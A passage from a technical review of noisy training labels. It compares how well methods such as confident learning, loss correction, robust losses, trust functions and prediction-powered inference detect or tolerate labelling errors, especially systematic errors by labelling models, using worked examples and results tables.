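which takes the size of each entry and scales the entries to add up to 1. It then averages $q$ over all the examples with the same label. For a cat labelled as a dog, it finds the other class whose average pattern is most similar, which will often be "cat". It computes the gradient again with that label, and flags the photograph if the new pattern fits the cats better than the old one fitted the dogs.

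Li and colleagues compared the audit with confident learning in 11 image settings. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one.

| | Label-swap audit | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.958 | 0.969 |
| Share of flagged labels that were wrong | 94% | 85% |
| Estimated noise rate, as a share of the true rate | 74% | 93% |
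| Test accuracy after retraining without flagged examples | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Extra computing time for 50,000 small images | About 2.5 minutes | About 23 minutes |

The difference in AUC is not statistically significant, and both methods improved greatly on the 77.3% accuracy of the original models. The audit had a clear advantage when wrong labels always named a similar class. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Li and colleagues changed 40% of each class's labels to one related class. The audit's AUC was 0.935, compared with 0.691 for confident learning. A labelling model is likely to make errors of this kind, although most labels in every class were still correct in this test.

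The audit was much weaker on text, where its AUC averaged 0.72. On three standard language tasks with about 40% wrong labels, it usually flagged only 1% to 12% of examples once the models had memorised them. Many quality labels are for text, so this is a serious limitation. Li and colleagues also did not test model-generated labels.

### Consistent errors look correct

All of these methods use the labels as evidence of what each class looks like. Suppose a labeller marks all 3,000 well-formatted pages as good, but 1,000 of them are bad. A classifier trained on these labels will give any well-formatted page a probability close to 1 of being good, even if it did not train on that page. Confident learning then finds no conflict between the predictions and the labels, so it estimates a noise rate of zero for these pages. The margins will also be large from early in training, because formatting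 is easy to learn.

If the labeller makes such an error often but not always, a detector may flag the correct labels instead. In the earlier example of lecture transcripts, 80% were good but the labeller marked only 33% as good. A classifier trained on those labels would give "good" a lower probability than "bad" for a transcript, which would make the "good" labels look more suspicious. But 97% of the "good" labels are correct, and 72% of the "bad" labels are wrong. Removing the suspicious labels would therefore make the bias worse.

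RVL-CDIP, a widely used dataset, contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports an audit in which seven undergraduates spent about two years checking every label against written criteria. The project lead then reviewed each label that they rejected or were unsure about. Of the 40,000 labels in the test set, 11.8% were wrong or remained uncertain.

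Larson and Leach then ran confident learning with 11 classifiers trained on the original labels. The method estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the test labels were wrong, depending on the classifier. The pages it flagged contained only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. The classifier that agreed best with the original test labels gave the lowest estimate and found the fewest errors, presumably because it had learned the dataset's labelling patterns most thoroughly.

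An identity from Li and colleagues shows how a low estimate can go together with fairly precise flags:

$$\text{share flagged} = \text{noise rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}},$$

where recall is the share of wrong labels that the method flags and precision is the share of flags that are right. For the best classifier on RVL-CDIP, the recall was 10.5% and the precision 57.1%, so it flagged $11.8\% \times 10.5/57.1$, or 2.2%, of the pages. Someone who checked only these flags would find that most were right and could easily conclude that the method works.

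Flagging more pages still misses many wrong labels. When Larson and Leach flagged as many pages as there were wrong labels, starting with the most suspicious, they missed 60% to 66% of the errors. By the same measure, confident learning missed 17% to 45% of the real errors in the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues.

Many of the label errors in RVL-CDIP are systematic. The reviewers moved 3,878 pages from "letter" to another category, and 84% of these were memos. The test set also contains 54 placeholder pages with the message that an image is not available online, and 43 of them are labelled "advertisement". Every one of 45 classifiers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54, including the 11 with other labels.

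A classifier's prediction can also match a label for reasons unrelated to the page's content. Most of the pages carry identification codes from the lawsuits that made them public. A classifier given only features of these codes matched the original label 69% of the time.

Library staff probably assigned the labels in RVL-CDIP while indexing documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Although these labels did not come from a model, the lesson should also apply to labels that do, because the detector failed on errors that followed a pattern, and a classifier can learn such patterns whatever their source. A single labelling model may well make more consistent errors than a group of librarians.

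The gap between 11.8% and confident learning's estimates comes partly from how errors are defined. The dataset came without category definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote their own after reading thousands of pages. They say the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear, and their error count includes pages that fit more than one category. About 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, which may have helped the classifiers reproduce wrong labels.

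Even on this dataset, a flagged label was three to five times as likely to be wrong as a random one. Reviewers can therefore use confident learning to find errors faster, but not to determine how many there are.

### Labels produced by rules

Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to the case of model-generated labels, in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*. They used 19 text and tabular datasets whose training labels came from hand-written rules, such as one that marks a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant". Between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong. They applied four detectors, including AUM and a score based on confident learning, removed the least trusted examples, and trained a new classifier on the rest.

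The detectors tended to rate labels for rarer classes as more suspicious, because classifiers are often less confident about those classes. In a set of text messages of which about 10% were spam, the five labels that AUM rated most suspicious were all "spam", and three of them were correct. Removing such examples would leave the final classifier with even less spam to learn from.

Chibane and colleagues reduced this bias by calibrating the classifier, which means adjusting its probabilities to match how often each class is correct on a separate set of examples. After calibration, the five most suspicious text messages included two spam messages that the rules had missed. Across the 19 datasets, the detectors no longer removed rare classes faster than common ones, and the final classifiers had a significantly lower test loss. A few dozen calibration examples were enough to help, and using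 more than a few hundred added little.

The improvement seems to depend on correct labels for calibration. When the calibration set had the same kind of errors as the training set, results got worse about as often as they got better, although the paper calls calibration consistently beneficial. The team also used correctly labelled validation data to decide how many examples to remove. These experiments therefore show what detectors can do with a trusted set. The reported results don't include the share of the rules' errors that the detectors found.

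### A different language model as a second reader

Finding systematic errors requires information from outside the labels. One source is a second language model that reads each example without seeing its label. Because of its own training, it may detect that a well-formatted page has no content. In the study by Philippov and colleagues, language models improved the labels of an expert-annotated corpus, which suggests that they can assess examples well for some tasks.

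How much a second reader finds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. Suppose there are two classes, and the labeller and the second reader are each wrong on a share $e$ of examples. If the second reader repeats a share $r$ of the labeller's errors, the two disagree on

$$d = 2e(1-r)$$

of the examples, and half of these disputes are errors by the labeller. With an error rate of 10%:

| Labeller's errors that the second reader repeats | Labels in dispute | Labeller's errors found | Wrong labels among those not in dispute |
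|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 18% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 8% | 40% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

A low dispute rate can mean that the labels are good or that the two models make the same mistakes. When the models disagree on 8% of labels, the labeller's error rate could be 4% if they share no errors, 10% if the second model repeats 60% of the labeller's errors, or 20% if it repeats 80%.

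Language models share many errors, as the section on why errors do not cancel out showed. The overlaps in the political-science study described there imply that, if two models are equally accurate, one large language model repeats about 68% of another's errors but only about 40% of those made by RoBERTa, an older model. A different kind of model can therefore be a better check than another leading model, if it is accurate enough. A weak one disagrees with many correct labels, and people then have to settle those disagreements.

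To test for the formatting error, a developer could also strip the headings and lists from each page, score it again with the same labeller, and look closely at the pages whose scores change most. This tests for one suspected bias, so it won't reveal biases that nobody has thought of.

Some methods use a separate pre-trained model only to find similar examples, then flag any example whose label differs from its neighbours' labels. This avoids relying on a classifier that may have memorised wrong labels, but it still treats the neighbours' labels as evidence. If a page and its neighbours are all well formatted and all have the same wrong label, these methods will not flag it.

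### Human review of a random sample

People can estimate the noise rate by checking a random sample of labels, without a detector or any assumption about the pattern of errors. The sample must include labels that no method has flagged, because those can be wrong too.

Sampling separately within each range of scores makes the review more useful. Consider a hypothetical million pages and a budget of 900 reviews:

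| Score | Pages | Wrong labels | Simple random sample | Standard error (points) | Stratified sample | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 900,000 | 1% | 810 | 0.3 | 300 | 0.6 |
| 2 to 3 | 70,000 | 20% | 63 | 5.0 | 300 | 2.3 |
| Above 3 | 30,000 | 30% | 27 | 8.8 | 300 | 2.6 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 3.2% | 900 | 0.6 | 900 | 0.5 |

The two designs estimate the overall noise rate about equally well. But if a filter keeps only pages that score above 3, the simple sample contains just 27 of the pages that matter, and the stratified sample contains 300. To get the overall rate from the stratified sample, reviewers have to weight each range by its number of pages:

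$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.07 \times 20\% + 0.03 \times 30\% = 3.2\%.$$

The unweighted average would be 17%. A sample stratified only by score may still contain too few pages of a rare kind, such as lecture transcripts, to reveal that their scores are wrong. Developers who suspect that a particular kind of page is scored wrongly need to sample it separately. They can also use a detector to choose further labels for experts to check, as long as they keep these labels separate from the random sample when estimating the noise rate.

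In 2023 Larson and colleagues checked 1,000 training pages from each of RVL-CDIP's 16 categories, 5% of the training set. They estimated that 8.1% of pages had wrong labels and another 1.7% fit more than one category. A full review of the training set later found 9.0% and 1.5%. The sample estimates were within one percentage point of the full result, much closer than confident learning came on the test set.

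The sample's estimate was still too low by more than chance would explain. Larson and Leach suggest that reviewers who read a whole category see more of the difficult cases near its boundaries, and that some errors are noticeable only after reading many pages. For example, press releases appear under both "news article" and "presentation", and reviewers noticed that they were more common under "presentation" only after reading many pages from both.

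## Can training be made to tolerate wrong labels?

Developers can change the training so that wrong labels do less damage, without first having to find every one. Several methods do this well when errors are random or depend only on the class. Errors that depend on the features are harder to handle. Correcting them, like finding them, takes information from outside the labels, such as trusted examples or what a model learned before it saw the labels.

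### Correcting the loss

Suppose a labeller marks 40% of good pages as bad and 5% of bad pages as good. An ordinary student then predicts "good" only for pages with at least an 82% chance of being good, because of the shifted cut-off described earlier. Developers who know the two error rates can undo this shift.

*Forward correction* converts the student's prediction into a prediction of the label. If the student gives class $j$ the probability $u_j$, the probability of the label $k$ is

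$$\tilde u_k = \sum_j T_{jk}\,u_j,$$

where $T$ is the transition matrix. Training compares $\tilde u$ with the observed label. If the student thinks a page is 70% likely to be good, the label "good" should appear with probability $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.3$, or 43.5%. The student can therefore fit the noisy labels while its own output $u$ matches the true probabilities. After training, developers use $u$ and discard the matrix.

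In 2013 Natarajan and colleagues corrected the loss instead of the prediction. Let $\ell_{\text{good}}$ be the student's loss on a page if the page is good, and $\ell_{\text{bad}}$ its loss if the page is bad. Training uses these replacements:

$$\text{labelled good: } \frac{(1-\rho_-)\,\ell_{\text{good}} - \rho_+\,\ell_{\text{bad}}}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}, \qquad \text{labelled bad: } \frac{(1-\rho_+)\,\ell_{\text{bad}} - \rho_-\,\ell_{\text{good}}}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

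With $\rho_+ = 0.4$ and $\rho_- = 0.05$, they become

$$1.73\,\ell_{\text{good}} - 0.73\,\ell_{\text{bad}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.09\,\ell_{\text{bad}} - 0.09\,\ell_{\text{good}}.$$

A page that is truly good gets the first loss 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. The $\ell_{\text{bad}}$ terms cancel, and the average is $\ell_{\text{good}}$. For a truly bad page, the average is $\ell_{\text{bad}}$. The loss is therefore unbiased, so on average the student trains as if every label were correct. The loss also varies more at random, because changing one label changes it 1.8 times as much as in ordinary training.

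With two classes, an even simpler remedy is to train an ordinary student and lower its cut-off from 50% to 32.5%, because a page that is equally likely to be good or bad gets the label "good" 32.5% of the time.

Developers can estimate the error rates by running the labeller on a trusted set of pages and counting its mistakes. If it marks 80 of 200 good pages as bad, the estimate of $\rho_+$ is 40%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Even a rough estimate helps. If developers used 30% instead of the correct 40%, the student's cut-off would be 59%, much closer to 50% than the 82% it would be without correction.

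Sometimes nobody can run the labeller on new examples. In *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks*, Perantoni and Bruzzone (2025) study satellite images whose weak labels might come from outdated maps. They estimate a matrix for each source of labels by training a classifier on a small reliable dataset and comparing its predictions with that source's labels. They argue that a rough matrix is enough if it captures how the classes are related, although the classifier's own mistakes also enter the estimate. They also describe *backward correction*, which uses the inverse of the matrix to extend the unbiased loss to more than two classes. Prediction-powered training, covered in the next section, uses trusted labels without a transition matrix.

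Loss correction fails when the error rates vary with the features. In the earlier example of lecture transcripts, 80% were good, but the labeller marked only 33% as good. Suppose transcripts are 3% of all pages, half of the other pages are good, and the labeller mislabels 5% of those in each direction. Averaged over all pages, $\rho_+$ is 7.6%. Correcting with that figure changes the student's estimate for a transcript from 33% to 32%, slightly further from the true 80%. Using the transcripts' own error rates would give the correct estimate, but developers would have to know to look at transcripts separately. Even then, a random trusted set of 1,000 pages contains only about 30 of them.

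### Limiting the pull of each label

A *robust loss*, which needs no transition matrix, reduces the influence of labels to which the student assigns low probability, on the assumption that these labels are often wrong.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the student gives to the example's label. It pushes the label's score up in proportion to $1-p$, so the least plausible labels have the most influence. Generalised cross-entropy replaces it with

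$$\frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

which pushes the score up in proportion to $p^q(1-p)$. As $q$ approaches 0 the loss becomes cross-entropy, and at $q = 1$ it is $1-p$, which is mean absolute error up to a constant. The usual setting is 0.7.

| Student's probability for the given label | Push from cross-entropy | Push at $q = 0.7$ | Push at $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
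| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, go further with a loss that ignores any label to which the network assigns a probability below a cut-off. They use cross-entropy for the first pass over the data, because an untrained network would otherwise ignore many correct labels. They judged their losses mainly by how well the resulting networks helped to detect wrong labels, so their results are weaker evidence about a final student's accuracy.

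Robust losses can make image classifiers much more accurate when some training labels are wrong. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) compares them on CIFAR-10. When 40% of the labels had artificial errors that depended on the image, generalised cross-entropy raised accuracy from 57.9% to 79.9%. With the worst set of labels from human annotators, about 40% of which were wrong, it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 75.3%. The gain was only 1.9 points on human labels for the 100-class version of the dataset.

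These losses do not correct a labeller that is usually wrong about some kind of page. A student that minimises generalised cross-entropy exactly gives the label "good" a probability $p$ that satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{\tilde\eta}{1-\tilde\eta}\right)^{1/(1-q)},$$

where $\tilde\eta$ is the share of such pages labelled good. The student still switches its prediction at $\tilde\eta = 50\%$, so the shifted cut-off remains. For the transcripts, with $\tilde\eta = 33\%$ and $q = 0.7$, the formula gives 9%. The student is now more confident in the wrong answer, because the loss treats the minority of "good" labels as the suspicious ones. It also reduces the influence of correct labels on rare or difficult examples.

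Soft targets are another way to limit a label's influence on the student. If the labeller gives a page a 60% probability of being good, training stops raising the student's prediction once it reaches 60%. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier findings that soft pseudo-labels work better than hard ones in self-training. But soft labels don't help when the labeller is confident and wrong.

Most of these methods have settings to tune, and developers rarely have clean validation labels to tune them with. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) therefore describes tests in which noisy validation labels determine when training stops. Results that rely on clean validation labels may overstate how well a method works for developers who have none.

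### Selecting and weighting examples

Another approach is to train only on labels that seem correct. The most common rule keeps the examples with the smallest losses in each batch, because networks often fit correct labels before wrong ones. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) points out that some wrong labels have small losses too. A network that selects its own training data can therefore reinforce its mistakes.

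Co-teaching (2018) trains two networks, each of which selects small-loss examples for the other, in the hope that they make different mistakes. DivideMix (2020) fits two overlapping distributions to the losses, one for labels that are probably correct and one for the rest. It treats the doubtful examples as unlabelled, so it can still learn from the images even if their labels are wrong. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) notes that such methods require much more computation because they train several networks or repeat the selection.

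Small-loss selection keeps systematic errors because they are easy to learn. Once a student has learned that 67% of transcripts are labelled bad, a transcript labelled bad has a loss of $-\ln 0.67$, or 0.40, while one labelled good has a loss of 1.11. Selection therefore removes the transcripts labelled good first, as the error detectors in the previous section would, although nearly all of those labels are correct. If it removes all of them, the share of transcripts with wrong labels rises from 49% to 72%. Exchanging examples between two networks does not help, because both learn the same pattern.

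In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) tested these methods on 25,331 photographs of skin conditions in eight classes. They used fixed features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and trained only a small network on top. They changed labels at random or to a medically similar class. The table gives accuracy averaged over the eight classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

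| Method | Original labels | 40% random errors | 40% changed to a similar class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary training, linear classifier | 62.2% | 40.9% | 48.1% |
| Co-teaching | 63.2% | 50.5% | 35.1% |
| DivideMix | 62.1% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 63.4% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| Keeping labels that match predictions | 66.0% | 51.9% | 56.7% |

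Early-learning regularisation, which trains a network to keep its predictions close to its earlier ones, performed best when label errors were random, but did no better than ordinary training when the errors changed labels to a similar class. Co-teaching failed badly on errors of the second kind. It recognised no images from three rare classes, although its overall accuracy was still 68%. Co-teaching discards examples with large losses, and correctly labelled examples from small classes tend to have large losses because those classes are hard to learn.

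The random errors harmed ordinary training more than the same rate of errors between similar classes, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. The unequal class sizes probably explain this. The most common class has 12,875 images and the rarest has 239. If 40% of the most common class were mislabeled and spread evenly over the other seven classes, the rarest would receive about 736 wrong images, far more than the correct ones it contains.

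The method in the last row keeps an image only if a simple classifier's prediction matches its label. Li and Wang argue that this is more reliable than ranking by loss, but their figures don't clearly support this. When both rules kept about 40% of the images, ranking by loss gave a higher share of correct labels for both kinds of error (95% against 82%, and 82% against 79%). Matching predictions has the advantage that it needs no estimate of the noise rate. The errors in these tests were artificial, and *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* warns that such noise does not capture the complexity of real annotation errors.

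A trusted set gives selection some outside evidence. In 2018 Ren and colleagues proposed weighting each example by whether training on it would also improve the student's predictions on trusted examples. In simplified form, the weight is

$$w_i \propto \max(0,\; g_i \cdot g_{\text{trusted}}),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$ and $g_{\text{trusted}}$ the average gradient on the trusted set. If the trusted set contains enough transcripts correctly labelled good, a similar transcript labelled bad pulls the student in the opposite direction and gets a weight near zero. If the trusted set contains no transcripts, the method has little evidence against the wrong labels.

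### Tests on language models' own errors

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) is one of the few tests on real errors by recent language models. Using several kinds of prompt, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B found names in text and classified them, for instance as people or places. Students trained on these labels in the ordinary way scored within about three F1 points of their labeller on all four datasets. Students trained on correct labels instead scored 9 to 17 points higher.

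The team's method ignores a word during training if the student disagrees with its label but is not confident in its own prediction. It sets the confidence threshold from the training data, so it needs no clean labels. One version applies a single threshold to every disagreement. Other versions target one kind of error, such as names that the labeller missed or words that it labelled as names. These are the average F1 scores of a small student, DistilBERT, over three sets of labels per dataset:

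| Dataset | Ordinary training | One threshold for all disagreements | Only possible missed names | Only words labelled as names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases and chemicals (BC5CDR) | 69.6 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| News (NoiseBench) | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
| Mixed text (OntoNotes) | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 |

The single threshold never helped on average and sometimes did considerable harm. The best targeted version improved the average on each dataset, including a fourth taken from Wikipedia, by 0.8 to 2.0 points, a small part of the gap to training on correct labels.

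The best version differed between datasets, but in 9 of 12 sets of labels it targeted the labeller's most common kind of error. Someone without trusted labels would not know which kind that was, and choosing wrongly could make the student worse than ordinary training would. Merdjanovska and colleagues also cite 2023 research finding that a small clean set is more useful for fine-tuning the student than for choosing between methods.

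### Learning which labels to trust

A labeller's internal state may show that an answer is doubtful even when the answer looks confident. *Trust Functions* describes a small network that takes the labelling model's internal representation at the last token of its answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. Training this network requires a dataset with known answers, but it can be different from the one the student will learn from. The network then scores new labels, and the student trains on those with the highest scores.

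| Task | Labeller and student | Labeller | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Most trusted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
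| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The benefit of filtering ranges from very large to slight. Filtering closed nearly all of the gap to training on true labels for OLMo2 on general knowledge, but only about a fifth of it on chess. In mathematics, unfiltered labels already gave most of the improvement.

One student, a Qwen3 model, did better with trusted labels than with true ones, mainly because of which puzzles it trained on. It scored 44.1% with the labeller's moves on the trusted puzzles, and 43.6% with the official answers on the same puzzles. The network had favoured easier puzzles, but matching only their difficulty did not help this student. Some of the moves marked as wrong were also good alternatives. Students could then label puzzles for larger students, and a chain of students trained this way raised the final score to 48.2%.

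Developers also need to decide how many labels to keep. The researchers suggest testing a threshold on a small labelled sample. If $n$ sample labels pass the threshold and a share $\hat r$ of them is wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true share is no higher than

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 500 passing labels, 4% of them wrong, and $\delta = 0.05$, the upper limit on the true error rate is 9.5%. The guarantee applies to one threshold chosen in advance, so trying many thresholds weakens it. In the paper's example, a target of 10% wrong labels left only 16% of the data.

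Unlike small-loss selection, a trust function can learn to reject systematic errors, because known answers show where the labeller goes wrong. It is less reliable when the new task has a different format, such as chess moves after training on multiple-choice questions. It also requires access to the labeller's internal state, which companies selling model access often do not provide. Rejecting every doubtful transcript would leave the student with no transcripts.

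Rahman and Caragea (2025), in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, keep every label but weight each one. They first train two small classifiers on separate halves of a human-labelled set. For each text, they record the mean $c$ and standard deviation $v$, over time, of the probability each classifier gives to the language model's label. They then retrain both classifiers from scratch on the language model's labels, weighting each text by the second classifier's $c - v$ when training the first, and by the first's $c + v$ when training the second. If both have $c = 0.5$ and $v = 0.4$, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so the classifiers learn different things from uncertain texts. Finally, they train both on the human labels again.

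The method performed best on average among the 14 methods compared and had the lowest error on four of the five datasets. It also beat the language models that supplied its labels on four of the five datasets. Part of its advantage over the other methods may come from those labels, since many of the standard methods generate their own pseudo-labels.

The human labels give only limited protection against systematic errors, because the weights keep changing as the classifiers learn. Suppose a classifier trained on human labels gives a wrong label a probability of 20%. If it then learns the language model's error and gives the label 50%, 80% and 90% in the next three rounds, the average of the four probabilities is 60%. The weights for that label have risen to 0.33 and 0.87.

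### The case for ignoring the noise

Zhu and colleagues argue that developers may not need special training methods. They prove that training with no adjustment for noise comes close to the best worst-case guarantee any method can achieve from noisy labels alone. Given enough data, it finds the true class of every example except those whose most likely label is wrong, and no method can reliably recover the true class of those, as described earlier.

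Large networks can still memorise wrong labels, so the team recommends learning features without using the labels, freezing them, and training only a linear classifier. They tested this on the human-labelled versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with about 40% of the labels wrong.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ProMix, the best earlier method | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| Linear classifier, DINOv2 features | 95.7% | 83.2% |
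| Linear classifier, features learned from unlabelled CIFAR images | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| Linear classifier, raw pixels | 38.4% | 16.6% |

The features matter most. With features learned only from CIFAR images, the linear classifier was much worse than ProMix, so the comparison reflects the quality of DINOv2's features more than the best way to handle noise. In a fairer test that used DINOv2 features throughout, the best of four noise-handling methods improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by about one point, and none improved CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning the whole network was much riskier. With a smaller version of DINOv2, it raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% on correct labels but cut it from 91.1% to 67.4% on the noisy ones.

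Success also depends on how the errors are distributed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most common label was wrong for at most 4% of the CIFAR-10 images, although 40% of individual labels were wrong. When they added artificial errors that depended on the image, accuracy fell from 98.9% at 20% noise to 74.7% at 50%. A labelling model that is consistently wrong about some kind of example could do the same damage at a much lower noise rate.

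Li and Wang's later results limit the argument further. Li and Wang also used frozen DINOv2 features, but methods for handling label noise improved on ordinary training by up to ten points. The linear classifier did worse than a small network even with the original labels. Ignoring the noise seems to work best when the features separate the classes well and no class is very rare.

### Confining unwanted knowledge to removable parts

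When labels are used to filter out documents whose content a language model should not learn, every document the labeller missed stays in the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping all the documents and controlling which parts of the model learn from them.

Selective gradient masking reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Documents labelled as unwanted change only that part. For some documents confidently labelled as harmless, training switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other documents train the whole network normally. After training, developers set the reserved part's weights to zero.

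The method can tolerate missed documents if they resemble the ones the labeller found. The reserved part already responds to the unwanted subject, so it absorbs much of what the model learns from the missed documents. The researchers tested this by training a model with 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish, then removing its Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After removal, the model did about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

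Shilov and colleagues also varied how often the labeller marked harmless text as unwanted. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the labeller found every Spanish story, and its advantage was greatest when the labeller found 40% to 80% of them. But the masked models were usually somewhat worse at English.

A second test used the real errors of Wikipedia's topic classifier. The aim was to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters. A weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally well, so a higher figure means the model predicts that text less well.

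| Articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Other subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than strict filtering did. On other subjects, masking set the model back by about 5% of the training compute, while the filtered models improved because they trained on more text about those subjects. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of biology text after masking or strict filtering, 85 million after weak filtering, and only 13 million after a method that suppresses knowledge in an already trained model.

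Neither test fully covers a labeller's systematic errors. The unlabelled Spanish stories were a random sample, so they closely resembled the labelled ones. In the Wikipedia test, the classifier that supplied the labels also chose the biology articles used for evaluation, so any kind of biology article it consistently missed would also be missing from the evaluation. If a document looks unlike everything the labeller flags, what the model learns from it may end up in the rest of the network instead of the reserved part. The models were also far smaller than current ones, and the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone do something dangerous.

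## What can a small set of trusted human labels do?

A trusted set provides evidence from outside the labeller about the labeller's systematic errors. Even 500 human labels can show how far the labeller's output is off on average, although they show much less about any one kind of page.

### Correcting a count

Suppose a model marks 30% of a million pages as good. People then label 500 of the pages, chosen at random. On these 500, the model marks 31% as good and people mark 25%. The model's figure is 6 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the million pages is 30% − 6%, or 24%.

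This method is called *prediction-powered inference*, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j),$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the large set that the labeller marks as good and $m$ is the number of human-labelled pages. For page $j$, $\hat Y_j$ is the labeller's label and $Y_j$ the human one, with 1 for good and 0 for bad.

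The estimate is unbiased however poor the labeller is, as long as the human-labelled pages are a random sample and the human labels are correct. A poor labeller only makes it less precise. When the large set is very large, the variance is about

$$\frac{d - b^2}{m},$$

where $d$ is the share of pages on which the labeller and people disagree, and $b$ is the labeller's average error. Suppose that in the sample of 500 the labeller marked 40 bad pages as good and 10 good pages as bad. Then $d$ is 10% and $b$ is 6%, and several ways of estimating the share of good pages compare as follows:

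| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller's labels only | 30% | 0.05, plus a bias of about 6 |
| Human labels only | 25% | 1.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 24% | 1.4 |
| Tuned version | 24.3% | 1.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 23.8% | 1.6 |

The tuned version adds only part of the labeller's information to the human figure: $25\% + \lambda\,(30\% - 31\%)$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the labeller, and 1 gives the ordinary method. The best value in this example is about 0.71. Tuning matters more with a worse labeller. If the labeller disagreed with people on 20% of pages instead of 10%, with the same average error, the untuned standard error would be 2.0 points, slightly larger than with the human labels alone.

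The Rogan–Gladen correction (1978) estimates the labeller's error rate for each class from the trusted set, then solves for the true share. Chen and colleagues prove that the correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples, and it also did worse in their simulations.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when the large set is much larger than the human-labelled one, the share of human labels the tuned method saves is about the square of the correlation between the automatic and human scores. In the example the correlation is 0.76, so the method saves 58%, and 500 human labels with it are as useful as about 1,190 without it. With a correlation of 0.5, it would save only 25%. Gao and colleagues compare translation systems, so they apply the rule to the difference between two systems' scores on the same text. An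 automatic score that correlates negatively with human scores can also help, because the method can reverse its sign.

The correction applies only to the total and does not identify which pages have wrong labels, so a developer who filters by those labels still keeps the same bad pages. A correction for all pages also does not hold for lecture transcripts alone. They need a separate correction, which can be estimated only if people have labelled enough transcripts.

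### Why the seed set cannot serve as the trusted set

Comparing the labeller with the human labels it learned from would save money but may not reveal its errors, because training has already fitted it to those labels. If people marked 25% of the seed pages as good, the labeller may well mark 25% of them as good too. The correction would then be zero, and the estimate for the million pages would stay at 30%.

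Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeDPO* that the same thing happens when human labels correct a student's training. A milder version affects prompted language models. If developers try 20 prompts and keep the one that agrees best with 100 human labels, part of that agreement is luck, so agreement will probably be lower on new pages.

Cross-fitting lets developers use the same human labels both to train a labeller and to measure its errors. They train several labellers, holding out a different part of the human labels each time, and measure each labeller's errors on the part it wasn't trained on, as in the cross-validation used for confident learning.

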